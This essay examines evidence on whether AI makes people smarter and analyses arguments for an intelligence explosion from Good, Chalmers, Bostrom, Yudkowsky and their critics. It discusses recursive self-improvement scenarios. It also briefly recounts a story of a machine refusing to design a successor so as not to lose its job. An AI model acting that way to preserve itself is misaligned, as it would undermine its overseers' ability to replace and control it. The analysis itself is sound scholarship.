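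Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, thought people should improve the whole system made up of a person and their language, tools, methods and training. For *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write with it. Writing became much slower, though the writer was just as intelligent. Engelbart wondered how differently civilization would have developed if every pencil had been that hard to use.

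In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that amplifying human intelligence might be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an independent machine mind. He also guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". If he was right, people with computers could get perfect scores on IQ tests more than thirty years ago, and no intelligence explosion followed. A perfect score with a computer's help may therefore show very little about what else the person and the computer can do.

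### What an experiment has to measure

Ana's puzzle scores showed the difference between joint performance and retained ability. Researchers also need to measure transfer, which is how well a person does without the system on kinds of task they never practised with it. Ana would show transfer if she spent a year on pattern puzzles with a model and her unaided algebra and essays also improved. If only her unaided puzzle scores improved, the gain could come from practice, as with the boy who raised his score on one subtest from 10 to 16.

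A complete trial would randomly assign people to use a model or not. Otherwise the keenest or most able people might choose the model, and their results would make it look better than it is. As in Ana's case, everyone would take a test alone before and after, and the final test would include unfamiliar tasks. Nearly all trials so far have only some of these features, and most last less than a day.

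### What people get done with a model

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used older kinds of AI that classify images or predict outcomes. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

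The reason was usually that people did not know when to trust the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but the two together were right only 69% of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI at a task also tended to be better at deciding when to accept its answer. Few of the experiments tested tasks such as writing, where a person can build on the AI's draft, but those that did gave more promising results than experiments on choosing between fixed options.

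Those experiments used technology that is now outdated. Two later trials had people use language models for longer and more realistic work. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer).

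METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both uncertainty ranges include no change. The true speed-up is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. METR therefore considered its figures unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

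In the other trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and other researchers gave laboratory tasks to 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use language models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. However, the people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped these beginners,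 but they did not turn them into experts.

Trials like these compare people doing the same task with and without AI, so they leave out work that nobody would have tried without it. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers asked 331 Microsoft developers which kinds of work AI had newly put within their reach. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their abilities. The second group matters for intelligence amplification because measuring time saved on familiar tasks would miss their gain. But the figures rely on the developers' own accounts, and nobody tested what they could have done without AI or whether the new work was any good.

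### What people can do afterwards

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those with only their books and notes. Pupils who used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had never had it, despite their much higher practice scores.

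Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after about ten minutes. They paid people online to work through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the correct answers, so they could get one just by typing "answer?" The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

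The comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that check by copying from GPT-5, even if they couldn't do fractions at all. The group with AI may therefore have kept more weak participants. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), an effect of 0.20 SDs instead of 0.45, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss is probably real, but 0.20 SDs is the better estimate of its size.

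In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied widely with how people had used GPT-5. Of those who had it, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. This doesn't show that asking for hints protects people's ability to solve problems, because the participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. The few who didn't use it at all solved 89%. Neither they nor the control group had help from GPT-5, so the difference between them can't be an effect of AI. Most likely the people who ignored it were more confident or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have differed from the others in the same way.

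Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to testing people the way Ana was tested. Their 124 participants, all graduates, put six objects in order by following five logical rules. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with help available to some of them, and then alone again. The help was simulated and did not come from a language model. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

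All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first phase and the last, people who had no access to help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been given cheap help took longer on each puzzle. With around 40 people in each group, the difference in improvement could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase, and overestimated it for those who had used help. An employer who judges a trainee by work done with AI could also overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

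In the logic-puzzle trial, even the people with cheap help finished better than they had started, but they gained less than people who had practised alone. The other trials also compared AI users with people who got more practice at thinking for themselves. These results therefore don't prove that AI makes people less able than they were before.

The same thing can happen to adults learning a skill for their jobs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The biggest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors. People with the assistant took about 23 minutes to finish the task, compared with about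 25 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had the assistant do all of the coding finished faster but learned little about the library.

A trial at Harvard, by contrast, found that students gained more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a class. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one topic in class and another with the tutor at home, and half of the students had the tutor first. The typical score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 after a class, but to 4.5 after a session with the tutor. Students also needed less time with the tutor, typically 49 minutes instead of an hour. Kestin and colleagues estimated the tutor's advantage at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations.

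The teachers wrote the tutor's instructions. They supplied worked solutions to prevent mistakes, and told it to reveal one step at a time and let the student do the thinking. That is a likely reason the results differ from those with ordinary chatbots. But the comparison groups also differed. The Turkish pupils without AI practised mathematics on their own, while the Harvard students without AI sat in a class that moved at one speed for everybody. The test also came straight after each lesson, and nobody checked how much the students remembered months later.

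So language models can help people learn, which is a real gain in retained ability. But none of these trials shows that the gain carries over broadly to other skills. The pupils, students and programmers took tests on the material they had just studied, and nobody tested whether getting better at physics made them better at anything else. The trials also used older models than those of late 2026. A stronger model could be a better tutor, but it would also leave people with fewer problems they have to solve themselves.

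### Why people misjudge their own gains

After the first METR trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, so a survey alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied this kind of error in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025). They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and let them use ChatGPT. People got about three more problems right than earlier test takers who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their results less accurately.

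The gain of three problems is less certain than the overestimate because it comes from a comparison with people who took the test on another occasion and perhaps cared more about the result. The researchers could measure the overestimate without a comparison group by checking each person's guess against their actual score. A fluent explanation probably makes an answer feel right even when it is wrong, so even a sincere report that a model has made someone far more intelligent is weak evidence that it has.

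### Converting an effect into IQ points

Researchers usually report the result of a trial as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups in SDs:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / SD

The effect size d is measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 15 points on the IQ scale, so multiplying d by 15 gives a figure that looks like IQ points. A gain of half a standard deviation becomes 7.5 points, which would move someone from the middle of the group to above 69% of it, but only on the task in the trial.

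| Trial | Comparison | Effect in SDs | Multiplied by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Working with AI or alone | +0.64 | +10 |
| Kestin and colleagues | Physics test after an AI tutor or a class | +0.73 to +1.3 | +11 to +20 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions without AI, after practice with or without it | −0.20 | −3 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programming quiz after learning with or without AI | −0.74 | −11 |

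None of the figures in the last column is a change in IQ. Suppose training raises a person's score by half an SD on one of the seven subtests that make up a full IQ. Subtests have an SD of 3, so the gain is 1.5 scaled points, which near the average adds only about 1.5 points to the person's IQ. Half an SD of IQ would be 7.5 points, but the person gains less because their scores on the other six subtests have not changed.

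The size of an SD also depends on who took part. Suppose a tutor raises physics scores by two marks. Among students at a selective university, who are all fairly good at physics, the SD might be two marks, so the gain is one SD, or 15 points. In the general population the SD might be six marks, so the same two-mark gain would be a third of an SD, or 5 points.

Raising an IQ from 100 to 200 requires a gain of 6.67 SDs. That would take more than thirteen gains of half an SD, each applying to everything the test covers and adding fully to the ones before. Even the top of the Harvard range, 1.3 SDs on a single topic, is less than a fifth of the required gain.

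An effect that large would be very easy to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each of two groups:

n = 16 / d²

By this formula, detecting a gain of half an SD takes 64 people. Detecting a tenth of an SD, or 1.5 IQ points, takes 1,600, so every trial so far could easily have missed a small rise in general ability. For a gain of 6.67 SDs, or 100 IQ points, the formula gives less than one person. If language models had raised heavy users' unaided IQs from 100 to near 200, a psychologist could have found out by testing a handful of them, because they would all have reached the test's ceiling of about 160.

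### How a blogger reached an IQ of 205

In February 2026, AI Central's *AI Makes You Smarter* gave an "effective" IQ of about 205 for one person working with four AI systems. The blogger began with an estimate of 172 for his work alone, then added 23 points for an AI that contributed ideas and 10 for three more that looked for mistakes:

172 + 23 + 10 = 205

The starting figure is an estimate based on the blogger's own writing about natural selection, not a test score. The estimate ranges from 172 to 180, and the calculation uses 172. Starting from 180 would have given 213. On the normal curve, about one person in 1.3 million scores 172 or higher and about one in 20 million scores 180 or higher, so the starting figure is already very uncertain before any effect of AI is added.

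The 23 points come from an assumption that one AI collaborator adds about 1.5 SDs. The post mentions no experiment that measured this, and the average gain in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined was less than half as large. A 23-point gain also means different things for different people. It would move an average person to about the top 6% of the population, and the blogger from one in 1.3 million to one in 8 billion. There is no reason to expect the same assistant to do both.

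The last 10 points work out to about 3.3 for each AI that checks for mistakes. If points added up this way, 29 more checkers would bring the total above 300. The blogger notes that the gains are not strictly additive but adds them anyway, as Gawdat does in his forecast.

The blogger then had three other AI systems make the estimate, and got 220, 215 and 210. The differences between these figures are larger than they look, because a score of 220 is about 2,000 times rarer than one of 205. Their rough agreement is also poor evidence that the method works, since AI systems that learned from similar text and received the same description could easily make the same mistake, and none of them had any test results to check against.

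In another post, AI Central puts the gain at 2 SDs, or 30 points, based on results rather than arithmetic. The blogger claims to have used AI to do things that should require an IQ of 205 to 215, including refuting evolution by natural selection, but biologists have overwhelming evidence for natural selection. Even a real discovery wouldn't show that an IQ that high was needed, since nobody has given the same problem to people who score 205.

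The post is still right that one person with several models can do work that the person couldn't do alone. To measure this, someone could give similar problems to the blogger alone, to the models alone, and to the blogger and models together, and have judges grade the answers without knowing who produced them.

### When help becomes replacement

Two subtractions show how much each side contributes to a joint result:

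what the model adds = joint score − person's score alone

what the person adds = joint score − model's score alone

Ana scores 20 alone, the model scores 34 alone, and together they score 33. The model raises Ana's score by 13, but she lowers its score by 1, so she would have done better to copy its answers. The people who checked hotel reviews lowered their AI's result by 4 percentage points, while those who identified birds raised theirs by 17. When a person lowers the model's result or leaves it unchanged, the model has replaced the person at that task, even if the person still hands in the work.

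Another way to find out is to test a different person with the same model. Suppose Ben solves only 10 of the puzzles alone but also scores 33 with the model. The joint score then depends on the model and not on who is using it, so neither 33 measures human intelligence. If Ana reliably outscores Ben when both use the model, her own ability still contributes to the joint score.

Ability is harder to measure in research mathematics and computer science, because people contribute in ways that a score doesn't capture. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades (Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*). A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. A linear-time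 algorithm finds it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices, and another algorithm that makes none but takes very slightly more than linear time. The new algorithm is the first to take linear time without making random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that his wife, Dana, spent about two years on the problem (Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

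In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas behind the solution were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

Together, the three computer scientists and the model did what specialists had failed to do in decades of trying. But the model produced the idea, which was the hardest step, so it would be odd to count the result as evidence that the computer scientists now think at a higher level. They did recognize that the solution was correct, which is the kind of selection Ashby had in mind. Their training mattered here, because a beginner could not have checked the same output by reading it. They presumably also understand spanning trees better than before, and they will keep that knowledge.

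Computers can take over part of people's role in checking proofs. AI companies now often publish proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Aaronson considers that check much stricter than what mathematicians normally require of a journal article. When a Lean proof exists, people don't have to confirm that the steps are valid, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they care about and to understand why the result is true.

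In *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee expects that such authors would be unable to explain their result well or say what to study next.

The STOC call for papers allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. Every author must be human, nobody may appear on more than five papers, and each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The video is only a rough test of retained ability, because a model can write the script. Questions from an audience would be harder to prepare for.

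STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. This increase in output is not good evidence that theoretical computer scientists became twice as able in a year. The committee anticipated much of the growth and expected many more mediocre papers.

### The person with the tool

One reply is that what matters is how well people perform with their tools. Nobody asks accountants to work without calculators or thinks less of historians for writing things down. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Writing may have weakened memory, but few people would give it up to get that memory back. Engelbart would have agreed that people and their tools should be studied as one system.

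The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it as other people use their memory. On that view, if Ana always has a model with her, its ability to solve puzzles could count as hers.

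But the comparison depends on Otto trusting his notebook as automatically as other people trust their memories. He wrote the entries himself, and they don't change. A language model can give a new answer that is fluent but wrong, so its user has to be able to catch mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the programmers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding and fixing errors.

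Calculators are a better precedent because researchers have studied their effects on learning. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills and often improved them. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where regular use seemed to hold back basic skills. These results are a good reason not to assume that every mental tool weakens its users. But a language model can solve the whole problem, whereas a pupil with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do.

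For many purposes the reply is correct. Patients want the right diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, and a laboratory that wants faster research needs better results, whether or not its researchers would score higher without their computers. But anyone who gives this reply must drop the claim that people themselves become more intelligent, because the ability belongs to the person and the tool together and goes away with the tool. The reply also holds only while the person keeps contributing. If Ana and Ben both score 33 with the same model, calling the combination an amplified human adds nothing to a description of the model.

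The figure of 200 is also wrong. If the test scores a person and a model together, the norming sample has to consist of people with models too. Suppose that test takers with the same model as Ana average 33.5 right answers out of 36, with an SD of 0.5. Her score of 33 is then one SD below average, so her IQ with the model is 85.

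## Laying out the argument for an intelligence explosion

If Ana can do more with a model than she can alone, she might also be able to use it to build a better model, and then use that one to build an even better one. The standard argument that this process would lead to an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, who was writing about a machine that needs no human partner.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

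Good was a British mathematician and statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's own idea back to 1959.

The often-quoted version of the argument takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper that is mostly about the brain. Good built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that an idea corresponds to a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added smaller groups, which stay active for some seconds afterwards and influence which idea comes next. He hoped this would explain how people recall things and understand meaning, and that engineers could copy it.

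He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learns from reward and punishment and is good with ordinary language. This describes a modern language model fairly well, although he also thought that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

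Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, and neither would a machine that was slightly better than the best person at everything. Written out in full, the argument from this definition to an explosion has seven premises:

1. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good's forecast)
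2. The machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. (True by definition)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Stated)
4. So the machine can design better machines than people can. (Follows from 2 and 3)
5. Each new machine is also a better designer than the one before. (Unstated)
6. The gain at each step is large enough for the gains to add up to something enormous. (Unstated)
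7. Each step comes soon enough after the last. (Unstated)

The conclusion is that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion depends mostly on the unstated premises. Suppose each machine is 10% more able than its designer. It would take 49 rounds of design to produce a machine 100 times as able as the first. That is about four years if each round takes a month, but nearly five centuries if each takes ten years. Premises 1 to 5 are true in both cases, but the second is too slow to be called an explosion.

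Good came closest to discussing the size of the gain in a reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure, and it covers only the first step.

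Good also considered whether the machine would cooperate. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His best-known remark is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Later writers often leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

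### Vinge on what nobody can predict

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) helped popularize the word "singularity" for what Good had described. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for ever faster technical progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Without that, he thought, people would only get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed.

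Vinge also argued that no one currently understands the world well enough to predict what happens after that point. A forecaster would have to think as well as a much better thinker to foresee exactly what it will do. This argument limits what anyone can say about the aftermath but doesn't make an explosion more likely. A forecaster who accepts it can't also give a date by which an explosion will have raised IQs to 300.

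Still, people can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing how it will get there. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was, but they could predict that it would win.

### Chalmers's premises

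The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part is false. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
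2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's version, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the process could be much slower than most people imagine. Each premise also has an exception for what he calls defeaters, which are disasters, resource shortages, unwillingness to build the next system, and deliberate prevention. He thinks unwillingness and prevention are the most likely reasons an explosion might not happen.

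Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children is a reliable way to produce human-level intelligence, but parents can't keep refining the method to get ever smarter ones. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure once it works, and Chalmers calls such methods extendible.

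The third premise is Good's argument again, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the ability of the best system that x can design. For any system a that is more able than a system b, the thesis is

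G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people have an ability of 100 and the best machine they can design has an ability of 110, which is 1.1 times theirs. By the thesis, the best machine that this one can design has an ability of at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next has at least 133.1, and so on without limit. The thesis also fills a gap in Good's argument, because premise 4 doesn't rule out a machine that designs better than people do but can't improve on itself.

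Without the thesis, the process can stop almost at once. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Ability rises from 100 to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, but never reaches 122. Each machine is better than its designer, so this is recursive self-improvement, but there is no explosion.

Chalmers treats speed separately. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to design the next, and the next runs twice as fast, the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. Ten rounds take just under four years. If each machine is also 10% more able than the last, the tenth new machine is 2.6 times as able as the first designer and about 1,000 times as fast. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are already close to them.

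His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that Turing's design ability was not vastly greater than an average person's, yet Turing helped design the computer, and average people design nothing comparable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's computers could not design anything. The example therefore doesn't show that ability keeps rising from one designer to the next.

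### If there is no single quantity to grow

Chalmers concedes that the proportionality thesis depends on the scale. The machines with abilities of 100, 110 and 121 improve by 10% at each step, but on a logarithmic scale their abilities are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the gains shrink from 2.07% to 2.03%. He therefore limits the argument to scales that match people's ordinary sense of what counts as a large difference in intelligence. This restriction is weak because people disagree about such differences, and no IQ scale can settle the disagreement, since IQ points only show rank order.

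Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, but Chalmers has a second version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can write still better programmers, G will explode. If a large enough rise in G always produces some rise in H, H will explode too.

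This is a good answer to the claim that an explosion makes no sense without a single measure of intelligence, but it also narrows the conclusion. Programming might improve enormously while judgement or the ability to run a company improves only a little, so each link between two abilities needs its own evidence. The language models of 2026 solved famous mathematical problems but failed to meet Epoch AI's standards for ordinary office work, which shows that some of these links can be weak.

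### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned the question into one about a rate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad gives the formula as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* describes the formula relating the two as true by definition, so the formula alone can't be evidence of an explosion. It is useful because it separates the designers' effort from the difficulty of the problem.

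The table compares four cases. In all of them, intelligence (I) starts at 1 and grows 10% a year at first.

| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 |
| Rises in proportion to I | Falls as 1/I | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Rises in proportion to I | Rises as I² | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

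In the third case, the formula gives infinite intelligence after ten years. In the fourth, growth slows down even though the system keeps working to improve itself. After one year, the four cases are almost identical, so a short record of rapid progress can't show which one is true.

Bostrom expects optimization power to rise sharply at what he calls the crossover, when the system itself starts to do much of the work. In his example, a constant effort by people has been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, which on his formula means that recalcitrance is falling as 1/I. The system then adds effort in proportion to its intelligence. If it contributes as much as the people do at the start, the monthly rate of change is

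0.0385 × (1 + I) × I

Under the formula, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom concluded that going from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI would probably take between minutes and a few years.

The weak point is the claim that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supports the 18-month doubling with advances in software and Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The research effort needed to keep chips doubling rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the recalcitrance of chip design was rising. He also objects to using transistor counts to measure intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

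Bostrom also expects low recalcitrance because a system could read far more text, run on more hardware, or need only one missing insight. Thorstad accepts that more text and hardware would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, and he considers the missing insight a mere possibility. Both criticisms are fair. Language models have since improved a great deal with more text and compute, but under the scaling law that describes those gains, each doubling helps less than the last, while Bostrom's example requires improvement to get easier.

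### Yudkowsky on returns

Yudkowsky asks how much more a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

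Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so it rose about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut the reactor down. The growth was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all of them had come out at once, the same k would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. This is why premises 6 and 7 in Good's argument are separate. A loop can have large enough returns to keep growing and still grow slowly because each round has to wait for something. With the same returns, an AI system that can improve its own software in an afternoon would improve faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

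Yudkowsky says explicitly that the reactor is not evidence about minds. He uses it to describe three possible outcomes.

If returns are well below 1, the process stalls. On many problems, each equal gain takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose an AI system puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the base-10 logarithm of that number, 3 units. If it adds those 3 to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets back 3.0013 units, and further rounds barely raise the return.

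If returns are slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth without any one system taking off alone. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that a world economy with machine workers would double every one to twelve months. Growth this fast would be extraordinary by historical standards, but millions of systems and companies would share in it.

If returns are far above 1 and come quickly, there is an explosion of the kind Good had in mind. Yudkowsky finds this plausible because an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own mind. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain or faster neurons. He also points out that in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, though he calls this comparison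 incredibly oversimplified. It suggests that better minds were not getting drastically harder to reach, but it is weak evidence about how fast a mind can improve its own design, because evolution was making the improvements.

### When good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Wealthy countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

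This objection applies to the premise that each design step brings a large enough gain. A defender can reply that capable machines would supply far more research effort than people can, because a developer can copy a machine that works. Thorstad answers that the problem itself is hard, whoever works on it, so machines would run out of easy discoveries too. He is right about that, but difficulty can rise during an explosion, as long as research effort rises faster. Researchers measure this balance with r, the returns to research.

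Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. But the chess result depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its Elo rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially.

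His warning against extending a steep curve is better supported. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It fitted the past well because population growth had been speeding up for a long time, but growth then slowed, and the world now has about 8 billion people. Bostrom's third case has the same mathematical form.

Thorstad disputes the claim that intelligence will increase by several orders of magnitude, producing machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He allows that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not severely hinder research that goes only somewhat beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore make an unlimited explosion less plausible, but they leave room for a rapid and important burst of progress that later slows.

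### Minds and their surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a mind always works as part of a larger system of bodies, tools, language and other people, so a designer's intelligence is not what matters most. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have had few words and no books. Very intelligent people today don't take over the world or solve every major problem. Getting close to human-level AI took billions of people and thousands of years of shared knowledge, so he sees no reason to think one AI system could build a better one alone.

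Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Chollet had cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems. If a coin has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a simple rule for learning from frequencies gives a chance of about two in three that the next toss will be heads. The rule would be useless in a world where the past had no connection with the future, but we don't live in such a world. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at nearly everything that matters in practice.

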